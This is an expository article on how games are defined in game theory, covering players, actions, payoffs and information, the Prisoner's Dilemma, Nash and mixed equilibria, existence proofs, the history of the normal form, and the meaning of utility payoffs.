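# Players, actions, payoffs and information: how a game is defined and written in normal form

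## What is a game made of?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several decision-makers choose. Chess is the standard example, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* also lists elections, wage bargaining, international negotiations and the arms race. Some of the reasoning is older, but John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* gave the subject its first general mathematical form in 1944, and economists, biologists, political scientists and philosophers now use it. A game in this sense is a description of who decides, what each of them can do, how each ranks the possible results, and what each knows when choosing. It need not be amusing or have a winner.

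### One decision-maker or several

Von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced the idea with the example of Robinson Crusoe. Alone on his island, Crusoe has to satisfy his wants as well as his goods allow. The calculation may be hard, but he controls nearly everything that affects the result. He can't control the weather, but it follows statistical laws, so he can assign probabilities to it and choose whatever does best on average. If he joins a society where he has to trade, he faces a different kind of problem. His result now depends partly on what other people do, and they are trying to do well for themselves while guessing at what he will do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called this "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems". They thought statistical assumptions could not deal with it, because the other people choose by reasoning much as he does.

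The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates what makes a situation a game with a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One bridge is safe, one carries a 10% chance of death from falling rocks, and one a 20% chance of death from cobras. A traveller with no enemies takes the safe bridge or, if it lies a day's hike upstream, weighs the hike against the risk from the rocks. The problem changes if a pursuer with a gun waits on the far bank at a bridge of her choosing. She would expect him at the safe bridge, so perhaps he should risk the rocks. But she can anticipate this, which sends him to the cobras, and she can anticipate that too. The crossing is now a game because the pursuer's choice of bridge depends on what she believes the traveller is thinking, whereas the risk from the rocks is the same whatever he thinks.

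Before writing down any numbers, the person building a model has to judge who is in a game with whom. The economist Eric Rasmusen gives several examples in *The Rules of the Game* (2005), the opening chapter of his textbook. Two newspaper publishers in one city are in a game with each other, since each knows that the other's price affects its own sales. They are not in a game with their readers, because each reader ignores his own tiny effect on the publisher. The US Air Force is not in a game with any single pilot it hires, but if the pilots form a union, it is in a game with the union.

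### The Dry Cleaners Game

In Rasmusen's main example, a firm called NewCleaner is thinking of opening a dry cleaning shop in a town that already has one, OldCleaner. NewCleaner worries that OldCleaner will respond with a price war. It also worries about a recession, which would lower what customers pay.

The players are the decision-makers, here the two firms. Customers affect the profits, but they react predictably to prices and don't try to change anyone's behaviour, so Rasmusen treats them as part of the surroundings.

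An action is a single choice open to a player. NewCleaner can enter or stay out, and OldCleaner can set a low price or a high one. A real entrant would also have to choose machines and staff, and it could start a price war of its own. Rasmusen leaves out the machines and staff because they don't affect whether NewCleaner enters, and the entrant's price war because NewCleaner could never drive its rival out and so would not want one.

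The recession is a move by "Nature", game theorists' name for chance. Nature brings a recession with probability 0.3 and leaves the economy normal with probability 0.7. Although Nature has its own place in the order of moves, Rasmusen calls it only a pseudo-player and, in lecture slides (2009), leaves students to explain why. The reason is that Nature has no preferences. Players choose what serves their own ends, so others can work out what they will do from their preferences. Threats and rewards can't influence Nature, so its probabilities stay the same whatever the firms do. The modeller has to supply these probabilities, whereas the probability of a low price should come out of the analysis.

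Payoffs are numbers that represent how each player ranks the results. Rasmusen states them in thousands of dollars and is open about having invented them; for a real market, he remarks, working out the payoffs is often the hardest part of the job. In a normal economy they are as follows, with NewCleaner's payoff first in each cell:

| Normal economy | OldCleaner: low price | OldCleaner: high price |
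|---|---|---|
| **NewCleaner: enter** | −100, −50 | 100, 100 |
| **NewCleaner: stay out** | 0, 50 | 0, 300 |

A recession takes 60 from every firm that is operating. OldCleaner always loses the 60, and NewCleaner loses it only by entering:

| Recession | OldCleaner: low price | OldCleaner: high price |
|---|---|---|
| **NewCleaner: enter** | −160, −110 | 40, 40 |
| **NewCleaner: stay out** | 0, −10 | 0, 240 |

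Information is what each player knows when choosing an action. OldCleaner sees whether NewCleaner has entered before it sets its price, but neither firm knows whether a recession is coming. Rasmusen expresses this through the order of play, in which NewCleaner moves first, then OldCleaner, then Nature. He would put Nature's move first if both firms knew whether a recession was coming, or between the firms' moves if only OldCleaner knew.

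With these payoffs, advance news of a recession would change nobody's choice, since entering and charging a high price both pay with or without one. The news would matter if a recession took 120 from each operating firm instead of 60. An entrant facing a high price would then earn 100 in a normal economy and lose 20 in a recession. Without advance news, NewCleaner can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−20) = 64 from entering, so it enters, but if it knows a recession is coming, it stays out. The players, actions and payoffs are the same in both cases, and only NewCleaner's knowledge differs.

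### Treating the rival as a coin flip

Using his original payoffs, Rasmusen works through what happens if NewCleaner treats OldCleaner the way Crusoe treats the weather and assigns equal probabilities to OldCleaner's two possible prices.

If NewCleaner enters and the price is high, its expected payoff (the average weighted by the probabilities) is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. If it enters and the price is low, its expected payoff is 0.7 × (−100) + 0.3 × (−160) = −118. With equal weight on the two prices, the expected payoff from entering is −18. Staying out gives 0, so NewCleaner stays out.

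Rasmusen sets out this reasoning to reject it. The arithmetic is correct, but the 50% has no basis and is inconsistent with OldCleaner's payoffs. Once NewCleaner has entered, a high price gives OldCleaner an expected 82 and a low price gives it 0.7 × (−50) + 0.3 × (−110) = −68. OldCleaner will therefore charge the high price. NewCleaner can work this out, so it expects 82 from entering and enters.

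Entry is worthwhile if the chance of a low price is below 41%, where the possible gain of 82 and loss of 118 balance. A guess of 50% is too high to justify entry. The better prediction depends on the payoffs being right. If OldCleaner expected a string of later entrants, it might accept a loss now to scare them off, and the game would then differ from the one in the tables.

The phrase "players, actions, payoffs, and information" comes from Rasmusen, as does its acronym, PAPI, which he was using by 1999 in his lecture overheads for *The Rules of the Game*. He calls the four elements together the rules of the game. He recommends the standard headings because they help a modeller specify everything that matters and help a reader who is only skimming.

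### How to read a payoff table

The most famous table in game theory is that of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dresher and Flood had already discovered its pattern of payoffs when the mathematician Albert Tucker made up the story of two prisoners to explain game theory to Stanford's psychology department. Tucker's notes date from May 1950, according to Rasmusen's *Chapter Introductions for "Readings in Games and Information"* (2000).

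This version comes from the economist Martin Osborne's textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium* (2004). The police hold two suspects in separate cells. They can convict both of a minor offence, but they need one suspect to inform on the other, or "fink", to convict anyone of the major crime. If both stay quiet, each serves one year. If only one finks, that one goes free and the other serves four years. If both fink, each serves three. Each suspect wants to spend as little time in prison as possible, so Osborne gives the four outcomes payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst, to show only their order.

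| | Suspect 2: Quiet | Suspect 2: Fink |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspect 1: Quiet** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Suspect 1: Fink** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suspect 1 chooses the row and suspect 2 chooses the column, so neither can pick a cell alone. The cell where the two choices meet holds both payoffs, suspect 1's first. In the top right cell, for instance, suspect 1 stays quiet and gets four years (payoff 0), while suspect 2 finks and goes free (payoff 3).

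A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other players' choices. We find suspect 1's best responses by comparing the first numbers in each column. If suspect 2 stays quiet, suspect 1 gets 2 from Quiet and 3 from Fink. If suspect 2 finks, suspect 1 gets 0 from Quiet and 1 from Fink. Fink is the best response in both cases. For suspect 2, we compare the second numbers in each row, and the best response is again Fink.

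When one action does better than another whatever the other players do, it strictly dominates that other action. Fink strictly dominates Quiet. Osborne's everyday example is a driver coming up to a red light. The left lane is empty. In the right lane stands a car that may turn right when the light changes, and if it does it will have to wait for a pedestrian. Should it turn, the driver is much better off on the left. Should it go straight on, the driver is still better off on the left than behind it. The driver has no need to guess what the other car will do, and neither suspect needs to guess about the other. (The full definition also lets a random mixture of actions do the dominating.)

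Most games are less obliging, and for them game theorists usually turn to the Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. A profile is a list with one action for each player, so each cell of the table is a profile. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's action is a best response to the actions of the others. The way to find one is to go through the cells and ask whether anybody could gain by changing their own action while the rest stay put:

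- Quiet, Quiet fails, because either suspect could switch to Fink and move from 2 to 3.
- Fink, Quiet fails, because suspect 2 could switch to Fink and move from 0 to 1. Quiet, Fink fails in the same way for suspect 1.
- Fink, Fink passes, because a suspect who switched to Quiet would drop from 1 to 0.

The only equilibrium gives each suspect a payoff of 1, though each would have received 2 if both had stayed quiet. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own action, but the outcome need not be good for the players.

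Another of Osborne's examples shows how equilibrium differs from dominance. Two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other prefers Stravinsky. If both go to Bach, the Bach lover gets 2 and the companion gets 1. If both go to Stravinsky, these payoffs are reversed. If they go to different concerts, both get 0. Neither concert dominates the other, since each person's best response is to go wherever the other goes, so there are two Nash equilibria, one at each concert. The definition doesn't determine which one will occur. Osborne explains that Nash equilibrium requires each player to choose the best action given a belief about the others, and that belief to be correct. Unlike the suspects, the concert-goers need correct beliefs to reach an equilibrium, because two sensible people who guess wrong about each other will go to different concerts.

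### Four items or three?

The suspects sit in separate cells, so neither knows what the other has done. As Rasmusen points out, this detail doesn't affect the result. Both would still fink if one heard the other's choice first. In the concert example, knowing the other player's choice matters a great deal. If the Bach lover buys a ticket and the companion sees it, the companion's best response is Bach, so both go to Bach even though the payoffs in the table haven't changed.

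Rasmusen lists information as one of the four essential elements of a game, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts what the players know when they choose as a crucial part of specifying one. The usual formal definition is shorter. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, starts from a model of one person's choice, which has a set of possible actions and a ranking of them. Extending it to many people gives a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's ranking of the profiles. Another Stanford Encyclopedia entry, *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), also writes a game as a mathematical object with three parts, but with a utility function (another name for a payoff function) in place of the ranking. Neither definition lists information separately, so either the mathematics leaves out what the players know, or the three parts already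 include it.

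## How is a game written as a formal object?

Osborne and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both define a game by its players, what each can do, and how each ranks or scores the results. In symbols, a game is a tuple, or ordered list, (N, (Aᵢ), (uᵢ)), where N is the set of players, (Aᵢ) gives a set of actions for each player i, and (uᵢ) gives a payoff function for each player i.

### The parts in symbols

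N is the set of players, {1, 2, …, n}. The numbers are only labels, so player 1 need not move before player 2 or matter more.

Aᵢ is the set of actions open to player i. Osborne does not restrict what the set can contain. An action can be one of two words, a price, a point in space, or a plan for responding to circumstances as they arise. In Cournot's 1838 model of competing firms, an action is any quantity of output from zero upward. In Hotelling's 1929 model of elections, a candidate's action is a position on a line of possible policies. When the actions are plans, game theorists usually call them strategies and write Sᵢ instead of Aᵢ, but the rest of the definition stays the same.

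The Cartesian product A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ is the set of all lists with one action from each player's set. Each list, a = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), is a profile. If player 1 has three actions and player 2 has two, there are 3 × 2 = 6 profiles, one for each cell of a table with three rows and two columns.

The payoff function uᵢ: A → ℝ gives player i a real number for every profile. It depends on the whole profile, not just player i's own action, and Osborne points out that this distinguishes a game from a collection of separate one-person problems. A candidate in Hotelling's model gets 1 for winning outright, 1/k for being one of k candidates tied for first place, and 0 for finishing behind anyone, so the payoff depends on the other candidates' positions as well as the candidate's own.

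The symbol a₋ᵢ stands for the profile a with player i's action removed, so it lists what all the other players do. The notation (bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) then stands for the full profile in which player i does bᵢ and the others do what they did in a.

In this notation the Prisoner's Dilemma is:

- N = {1, 2}
- A₁ = A₂ = {Quiet, Fink}
- u₁(Quiet, Quiet) = 2, u₁(Quiet, Fink) = 0, u₁(Fink, Quiet) = 3, u₁(Fink, Fink) = 1
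- u₂(Quiet, Quiet) = 2, u₂(Quiet, Fink) = 3, u₂(Fink, Quiet) = 0, u₂(Fink, Fink) = 1

These lines contain everything in the table. They omit the police, the cells and the prison terms, and game theory treats any other situation with the same tuple as the same game. Osborne mentions firms setting prices and countries in an arms race as examples.

Player i's best responses to a₋ᵢ form the set

Bᵢ(a₋ᵢ) = {aᵢ ∈ Aᵢ : uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every bᵢ ∈ Aᵢ}

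and a profile a is a Nash equilibrium if

aᵢ ∈ Bᵢ(a₋ᵢ) for every i ∈ N.

The sign ∈ means "belongs to". Bᵢ is a set because several actions may tie for best. For the suspects, B₁(Quiet) and B₁(Fink) are both {Fink}.

When each player has only two actions, the symbols add little to the table. They become useful when no table is possible, as in an example of Osborne's where two players each choose any number from zero upward. If player i chooses aᵢ and the other chooses aⱼ, player i's payoff is aᵢ(c + aⱼ − aᵢ), where c is a positive constant. If c is 10 and the other player chooses 4, the payoff is aᵢ(14 − aᵢ), which is zero at 0 and 14 and highest halfway between, at 7. In general, the best response is (c + aⱼ)/2. An equilibrium must satisfy both a₁ = (c + a₂)/2 and a₂ = (c + a₁)/2, and the only solution is a₁ = a₂ = c, so both players choose 10 when c is 10.

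### Rankings or numbers

Osborne defines a game in two ways. In the first, each player has only a preference relation, which ranks the profiles from best to worst. In the second, each player has a payoff function whose expected value also ranks lotteries (gambles in which chance decides the profile).

Suspect 1 likes freedom best, then one year in prison, then three, then four. This ranking doesn't determine whether she would take one year for certain over a coin flip between freedom and three years. If her payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 are meant for averaging, the coin flip is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as the certain year. If we raise the payoff for freedom from 3 to 10, the ranking stays the same, but she now prefers the coin flip.

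A ranking is enough to find best responses and Nash equilibria when nobody randomises, and to tell whether one action strictly dominates another. It isn't enough to tell whether a mixture of actions does so. Suppose a player gets the following payoffs, with the columns showing the other player's choice:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 1 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 3 |

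Neither Top nor Bottom dominates Middle, but tossing a coin between them strictly dominates it, because the coin toss has an expected payoff of 1.5 in either column. If both payoffs of 3 were 1.5 instead, the ranking of the payoffs would be the same, but the coin toss would have an expected payoff of only 0.75.

A game with chance moves requires numerical utilities even if the players never randomise. Luce and Raiffa (1957) make this point in a footnote to *Games and Decisions*, correcting the belief that only mixed strategies require them. When the rules include a chance move, the players' choices determine only the probability of each result, so each payoff is an average of the results' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. NewCleaner's payoff of 82 for entering against a high price was such an average, taken over recession and normal times.

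### Mixed strategies

In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins a penny from player 2 if the sides match and loses one if they differ.

| | Player 2: Heads | Player 2: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell the loser could have won by showing the other side, so no profile of actions is an equilibrium. A player whose choice the opponent can predict will lose. The remedy is to be unpredictable, and a mixed strategy does this by giving a probability to each of a player's actions. (An ordinary action, chosen for certain, is a pure strategy.)

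Write αᵢ(aᵢ) for the probability that player i's mixed strategy αᵢ gives to the action aᵢ. Player i's expected payoff is

Uᵢ(α) = the sum, over all profiles a in A, of α₁(a₁) × α₂(a₂) × … × αₙ(aₙ) × uᵢ(a).

A player's expected payoff is the average of the payoffs from each profile, weighted by the profile's probability. Suppose player 1 wins a penny when the coins match and loses one when they don't. If player 1 shows heads 60% of the time and player 2 shows heads 30% of the time, the coins match with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46, so player 1's expected payoff is 0.46 − 0.54 = −0.08 pennies a round. Player 2 could do better by always showing tails, and player 1 would then lose an average of 0.2 pennies a round. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads half the time, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

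The definition of equilibrium is the same as before, with mixed strategies in place of actions and Uᵢ in place of uᵢ. The expected payoff from a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs from the actions in it, so a mixture can be a best response only if every action in it is also a best response. A player who randomises in equilibrium must therefore be indifferent between those actions, which helps in calculating equilibria.

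In a game from Osborne, two players each choose B or C. Each gets 1 if both choose B, 2 if both choose C, and 0 if they differ. Both outcomes in which they match are pure equilibria, and there is also a mixed equilibrium. If the other player chooses B with probability p, B has an expected payoff of p and C has one of 2(1 − p), so the two are equal at p = 2/3. Changing the 2s to 3s preserves the players' ranking of the outcomes and the pure equilibria, but it moves the mixed equilibrium to p = 3/4. Players choose C less often in the mixed equilibrium when its payoff is higher, because each player's probabilities have to keep the other player indifferent.

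This oddity is one reason the interpretation of mixed strategies is disputed, though the mathematics is the same under each of the interpretations below. A player who is indifferent has no reason to use the equilibrium probabilities rather than any others. Osborne counts this against the concept and reports a 1973 reply by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose small influences, known only to the player concerned, raise or lower each player's payoffs. Each player then usually has one best action and takes it, but the choice looks random to the others. As the influences shrink, the frequencies of the actions approach those of the mixed equilibrium. The probabilities can also describe a population in which two-thirds of the people always choose B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the view that a mixed strategy expresses the opponents' uncertainty about what a player will do, in which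 case no player has to randomize.

### Nash's existence theorem

Matching Pennies has an equilibrium only if the players can use mixed strategies, which let them randomise over their actions. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. Nash (1951) gave a more direct proof in *Non-Cooperative Games*.

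The procedure starts from any profile of mixed strategies. For each player's actions, it calculates how much the player would gain by switching to that action while the others' strategies stay fixed, counting a loss as zero. It adds each gain to the action's current probability, then scales each player's results down to sum to 1. In Matching Pennies, if both players show heads for certain, player 2 loses 1 but would win 1 with tails, a gain of 2. Player 2's weights for heads and tails become 1 and 2, which scale to probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Player 1 is already winning and would not gain by switching, so player 1's strategy stays the same.

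This adjustment turns every profile of mixed strategies into another such profile, and it does so continuously, without jumps. A theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer applies here. It states that a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself leaves at least one point where it was. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.)

We still have to show that any profile the adjustment leaves unchanged is an equilibrium. At least one of the actions a player uses must do no better than the player's average, so its gain is zero. If any other action offered that player a gain, the scaling would reduce the probability of this one, and the profile would change. Since the profile doesn't change, no action offers any player a gain.

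The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but its proof doesn't give a method for finding one, because repeating the adjustment may not lead to a fixed point.

Without the finiteness conditions, a game may have no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. However the opponent chooses, even at random, a player can get as close as desired to certain victory by naming a large enough number. In an equilibrium both players would therefore have to be practically certain of winning, which is impossible. Some games with infinite action sets do have equilibria. Osborne cites a theorem that Glicksberg published in 1952, which says that a mixed equilibrium exists if there are finitely many players, each action set is a closed, bounded and convex set of points in ordinary space, and the payoff functions are continuous. The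 whole-number game doesn't meet these conditions because its action sets have no upper bound.

### Randomising together

The formula for the expected payoff multiplies the players' probabilities. That is correct only if they randomise independently, each with a private coin. Players who can watch the same random event, or related ones, have further possibilities, as a game of Osborne's shows:

| | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
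|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: B** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1: C** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If they randomise independently, the only equilibrium in which both mix has each choosing B with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67. A neutral device could instead pick one of the three cells other than (C, C), each with probability 1/3, and tell each player only their own action. A player who hears "B" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard B or C, so following the advice is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and switching to C is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. A player who hears "C" knows that the other heard B, so following the advice is worth 7 and switching to B is worth 6. Both do best to follow the advice, and each can expect (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

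Robert Aumann introduced this idea, the correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Osborne finds it about as appealing as the mixed equilibrium. He finds most correlated equilibria more appealing in one respect, because the action each player is told to take is strictly better for that player than any other. He notes, though, that the idea has found few applications.

### When one player's choice limits another's

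Writing the set of profiles as a product A₁ × … × Aₙ also assumes that every action in a player's set remains available whatever the others do. This is true of the suspects, since suspect 2 can fink whether or not suspect 1 does. It is not true of two farms that draw water from a channel carrying 10 units a day, because if one farm takes 7, the other can take at most 3. The possible profiles are the pairs of amounts that add up to at most 10. They fill a triangle on a graph, whereas the product of two intervals would fill a rectangle.

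Game theorists call such a limit a coupled constraint. Gerard Debreu studied games with these constraints in 1952, and in 1965 J. B. Rosen extended Nash's existence theorem to a large class of them. Rosen lets the possible profiles form any closed, bounded and convex set. An equilibrium is a possible profile from which no player can gain by moving alone to another possible profile. At least one equilibrium exists if the payoffs are continuous and each player's payoff is concave in that player's own choice, meaning that each additional unit adds no more to the payoff than the one before.

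The water channel meets these conditions if each farm wants as much water as it can get. It has many equilibria, because every division that uses all 10 units is one. Five units each is an equilibrium, and so is nine for one farm and one for the other, since the second farm would like more but none is left. Rosen also found stricter conditions that single out one equilibrium once the modeller has given each player a weight.

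Coupled constraints are awkward to combine with simultaneous choice. If both farms open their gates at dawn without consulting, each may try to take 7. The constraint rules this profile out but does not specify what happens instead. A modeller can make the set of profiles a product again by letting each farm demand anything from 0 to 10 and specifying what happens when total demand exceeds the supply. If the farms then share the water in proportion to their demands, each does best to demand 10, and they get 5 each. If both get nothing instead, every exact division of the 10 units is still an equilibrium.

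### Rules without preferences

The payoff function combines what happens when the players choose a profile with how much each player likes the result. A modeller who wants to separate these can start with a game form, which consists of the players, their action sets and a function g that assigns an outcome to every profile. Adding each player's preferences over the outcomes makes it a game. If vᵢ(x) is the number that player i attaches to outcome x, then player i's payoff from profile a is uᵢ(a) = vᵢ(g(a)).

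For the suspects, g is the police's offer, which turns (Quiet, Fink) into four years for suspect 1 and none for suspect 2. Each suspect is usually assumed to care only about their own sentence. If each instead wants to minimize the total years they both serve, the total is 2 if both stay quiet, 4 if one finks and 6 if both do. Quiet is then better whatever the other does, so it strictly dominates Fink and both stay quiet. The police's offer and the game form are unchanged, but the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

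Luce and Raiffa separate outcomes from payoffs when they introduce two-person games. The cells of their first table contain outcomes rather than numbers. For example, one player may pay the other $10 or choose any book from the other's library, or an employer may shut down production for six weeks while the workers lose six weeks' wages. They take the rules of the game to cover the strategies and outcomes, and add the players' preferences afterwards. Rasmusen, by contrast, counts the payoffs among the rules.

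The separation matters most to people who design institutions. A government that plans an auction can decide how bids determine the winner and the price, but it can't decide what the bidders want. An electoral system is also a game form. It takes ballots and produces a winner, and the game it creates depends on the voters' preferences. When nobody is designing an institution, the distinction is often dropped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as standard to treat the profile itself as the outcome, which makes g unnecessary.

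### From 1928 to the three-part list

John von Neumann's first definition of a game, in a German paper of 1928, was much longer than the modern one. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) describes its parts. A game had a set number of chance events and free choices, each with a finite number of possible results. The definition gave the probabilities for every chance event. For every free choice, it specified which player made the choice and which earlier results that player knew at the time. Each player also had a function that determined the player's gain from all the results together, and the players' gains had to add up to zero.

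Von Neumann then removed most of this. He had each player choose a strategy in advance, which is a complete plan covering every situation that might arise. Information had been an explicit item at the start of the paper, but now it was included only through the strategies, which covered whatever a player might learn during play. Each player therefore had just one choice to make, without knowing the others' choices. Von Neumann also combined all the chance events into one and replaced the gains with their expected values, so he could drop chance from the description. In the resulting form, each player picks a number that stands for a strategy, and a function of all the numbers gives each player's expected gain.

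Some of the credit belongs to the French mathematician Émile Borel, who published on games in the early 1920s. In 1953 his compatriot Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel was the true founder of the subject. Von Neumann maintained that he learned of Borel's notes only while correcting the page proofs of his own paper. Kjeldsen thinks the dates support this, since von Neumann lectured on his results in Göttingen in 1926 but waited until May 1928 to have them announced in Paris.

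Von Neumann and Morgenstern adopted the reduced description in their 1944 book and called it the normalized form. Their theory for more than two players dealt mainly with the coalitions that players might form. Nash assumed instead that everyone acts independently, and his definition no longer requires the payoffs to add up to zero. In his definition, a game has n players, each with a finite set of pure strategies and a payoff function that assigns a real number to every profile. In 1957 Luce and Raiffa presented the normal form as a numbered list of the players, the strategy sets and the payoff functions. They stated separately their assumptions about what the players know and their assumption that each player tries to get the highest payoff.

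### Definitions still in use

Authors still adjust the definition to suit their purposes. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Games, theory of*, they always assumed a finite set of players until the 1970s. Two recent papers keep the set finite but change other parts of the definition.

Crescenzi (2026), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, gives each player a ranking of the profiles that need not correspond to any payoff function. The ranking is complete (any two profiles are comparable) and transitive (if a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c). In a finite game, a payoff function can always represent such a ranking, because the profiles can be numbered from worst to best. With infinitely many profiles, such a function may not exist. For example, a player might care first about the amount of one good and consider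 the amount of a second good only to break ties. If both amounts vary continuously, there are not enough real numbers to represent that ranking.

Crescenzi shows how far one can get with rankings alone. He considers rules that pick out certain profiles of each game as its solutions, and asks for four properties:

- If every player has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, the profile of those strategies is a solution.
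- Removing strictly dominated strategies leaves the solutions unchanged.
- A solution remains one when players lose strategies that it doesn't use.
- A profile that solves two games also solves the game formed by merging their strategy sets.

The rule that selects exactly the Nash equilibria is the only one with all four properties. This holds for any class of games that contains certain smaller versions of its members, even when some of the games have no equilibrium.

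By contrast, Flesch, Kops and colleagues (2025) define a game with five parts in *A general definition of perfect equilibrium*. They study equilibria that survive small mistakes by the players. With finitely many actions, one can model mistakes by giving every action at least a tiny probability. This is impossible if an action can be any number between 0 and 1, because there are too many numbers for each to have a positive probability. So besides players, actions and payoffs, their definition specifies which sets of actions can have a probability and which ways of randomising are open to each player. They also attach payoffs directly to profiles of randomised strategies. These payoffs need not be averages of payoffs from single actions, though they are in most of their examples.

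### How many numbers a game needs

If each of n players has m actions, there are mⁿ action profiles. A full description of the game lists a payoff for each player in each profile, which takes n × mⁿ numbers. The Prisoner's Dilemma takes 2 × 2² = 8. Ten players with two actions each take 10 × 1,024 = 10,240, and twenty take 20 × 1,048,576, or about 21 million. Nobody could collect that many payoffs by asking people, and no computer could store the payoffs for a hundred players.

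The number of actions can also become very large when each action is a plan. Luce and Raiffa describe a game they call exceedingly simple, in which a player might have to choose at ten different points, with ten options at each. That player has 10¹⁰ (ten billion) plans. They say the normal form replaces the complexity of a game tree with "the numerical tedium of listing all available strategies". They thought this was worthwhile for proving general results about games, but hopeless for writing out most particular games.

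Most large games have some structure that makes the full table unnecessary. For example, twenty farmers might each decide whether to spray against a pest that spreads only between neighbouring fields. If each field borders three others, a farmer's payoff depends on four decisions, the farmer's own and those of the three neighbours. With two options each, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so sixteen numbers describe one farmer's payoffs and 20 × 16 = 320 describe everyone's. This is called a graphical game because one can draw the players as points and join those who affect each other directly. If n players have m options each and each player's payoff depends on d others, the game takes n × mᵈ⁺¹ numbers to describe, so a hundred farmers with three neighbours each would need 1,600.

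This makes the game shorter to describe, provided each farmer's payoff depends only on what she and her neighbours do. The farmers may still have to consider more distant fields when they reason about the game, because whether a neighbour sprays depends on what her other neighbours do, and that depends in turn on farms further away.

Other games can be written compactly because the players are interchangeable. Suppose twenty identical commuters choose between two roads and care only about the traffic. A commuter's payoff then depends on which road they take and how many of the other nineteen take the first road. With two roads and twenty possible counts, from 0 to 19, the whole game takes 40 numbers. If the payoffs follow a formula, they may not need to be listed at all. Cournot's firms can choose among infinitely many outputs, but a firm's payoff is always its own output times the market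 price at the total output, minus its costs.

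## What do the payoff numbers mean?

NewCleaner's payoff of 82 for entering was an average over good times and bad, and an average makes sense only if the numbers show more than the order of preference. Luce and Raiffa recall an old gamble that shows the problem with averaging money. A banker tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays the gambler $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The first possibility adds ½ × 2 = 1 dollar to the gambler's expected winnings, the second adds ¼ × 4 = 1, and every later one adds another dollar, so the expected winnings are infinite. Yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging what the money is worth to the gambler, which he took to be the logarithm of the amount. Luce and Raiffa object that many other curves also rise ever more slowly, and we have no way to tell which one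 fits a given person. They add that the usual reason for caring about averages, that results approach them over many repetitions, doesn't apply to someone who gambles once.

### From gambles to numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern turned the problem round. They began with a person's preferences among gambles and proved that, if those preferences are consistent in certain ways, we can give each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. These numbers are utilities, and a player's payoffs are utilities of this kind. Luce and Raiffa's version of the proof rests on six assumptions about someone who chooses among lotteries, meaning lists of prizes with known probabilities:

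- She can rank any two prizes, and her ranking is transitive.
- A lottery that has other lotteries as prizes is exactly as good as the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities.
- Every prize is exactly as good as some lottery between the best prize and the worst.
- Replacing a prize in a lottery with something equally good leaves the lottery equally good.
- Her preferences among lotteries are transitive too.
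- Between two lotteries that offer only the best and the worst prize, she prefers the one with the higher chance of the best.

Suppose a player ranks four prizes, A, B, C and D, from best to worst. We give A a utility of 1 and D a utility of 0. Then we offer her a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives her A with probability p and D otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and B when p is close to 0. If she is indifferent at p = 0.6, B has a utility of 0.6. If she finds C as good as a 20% chance of A, with D otherwise, C has a utility of 0.2.

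These two answers are enough to work out much harder choices. Suppose one lottery gives each prize a 25% chance, and another gives A a 15% chance, B 50%, C 15% and D 20%. If she replaces B and C with their equivalents, her overall chance of A is 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.45 in the first lottery and 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.48 in the second, so she prefers the second if she is consistent. These chances are the lotteries' expected utilities. Averaging is therefore correct even for a single gamble, because a utility of 0.6 means that a prize is as good to her as a 60% chance of the best prize.

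B has a higher utility than C because the player prefers B to C. Luce and Raiffa's list of common fallacies begins with the opposite reading, that she prefers B because its utility is higher.

The assumptions are open to doubt. Most people prefer a dollar to a cent, and a cent to death. By the third assumption, some gamble between the dollar and death must be as good as getting the cent for certain. Luce and Raiffa expect some sensible people to refuse the gamble at any odds, and others to accept it if the chance of death is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023), in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, gives a similar example with $100, $10 and slow fatal torture, and wonders whether someone who refuses is irrational.

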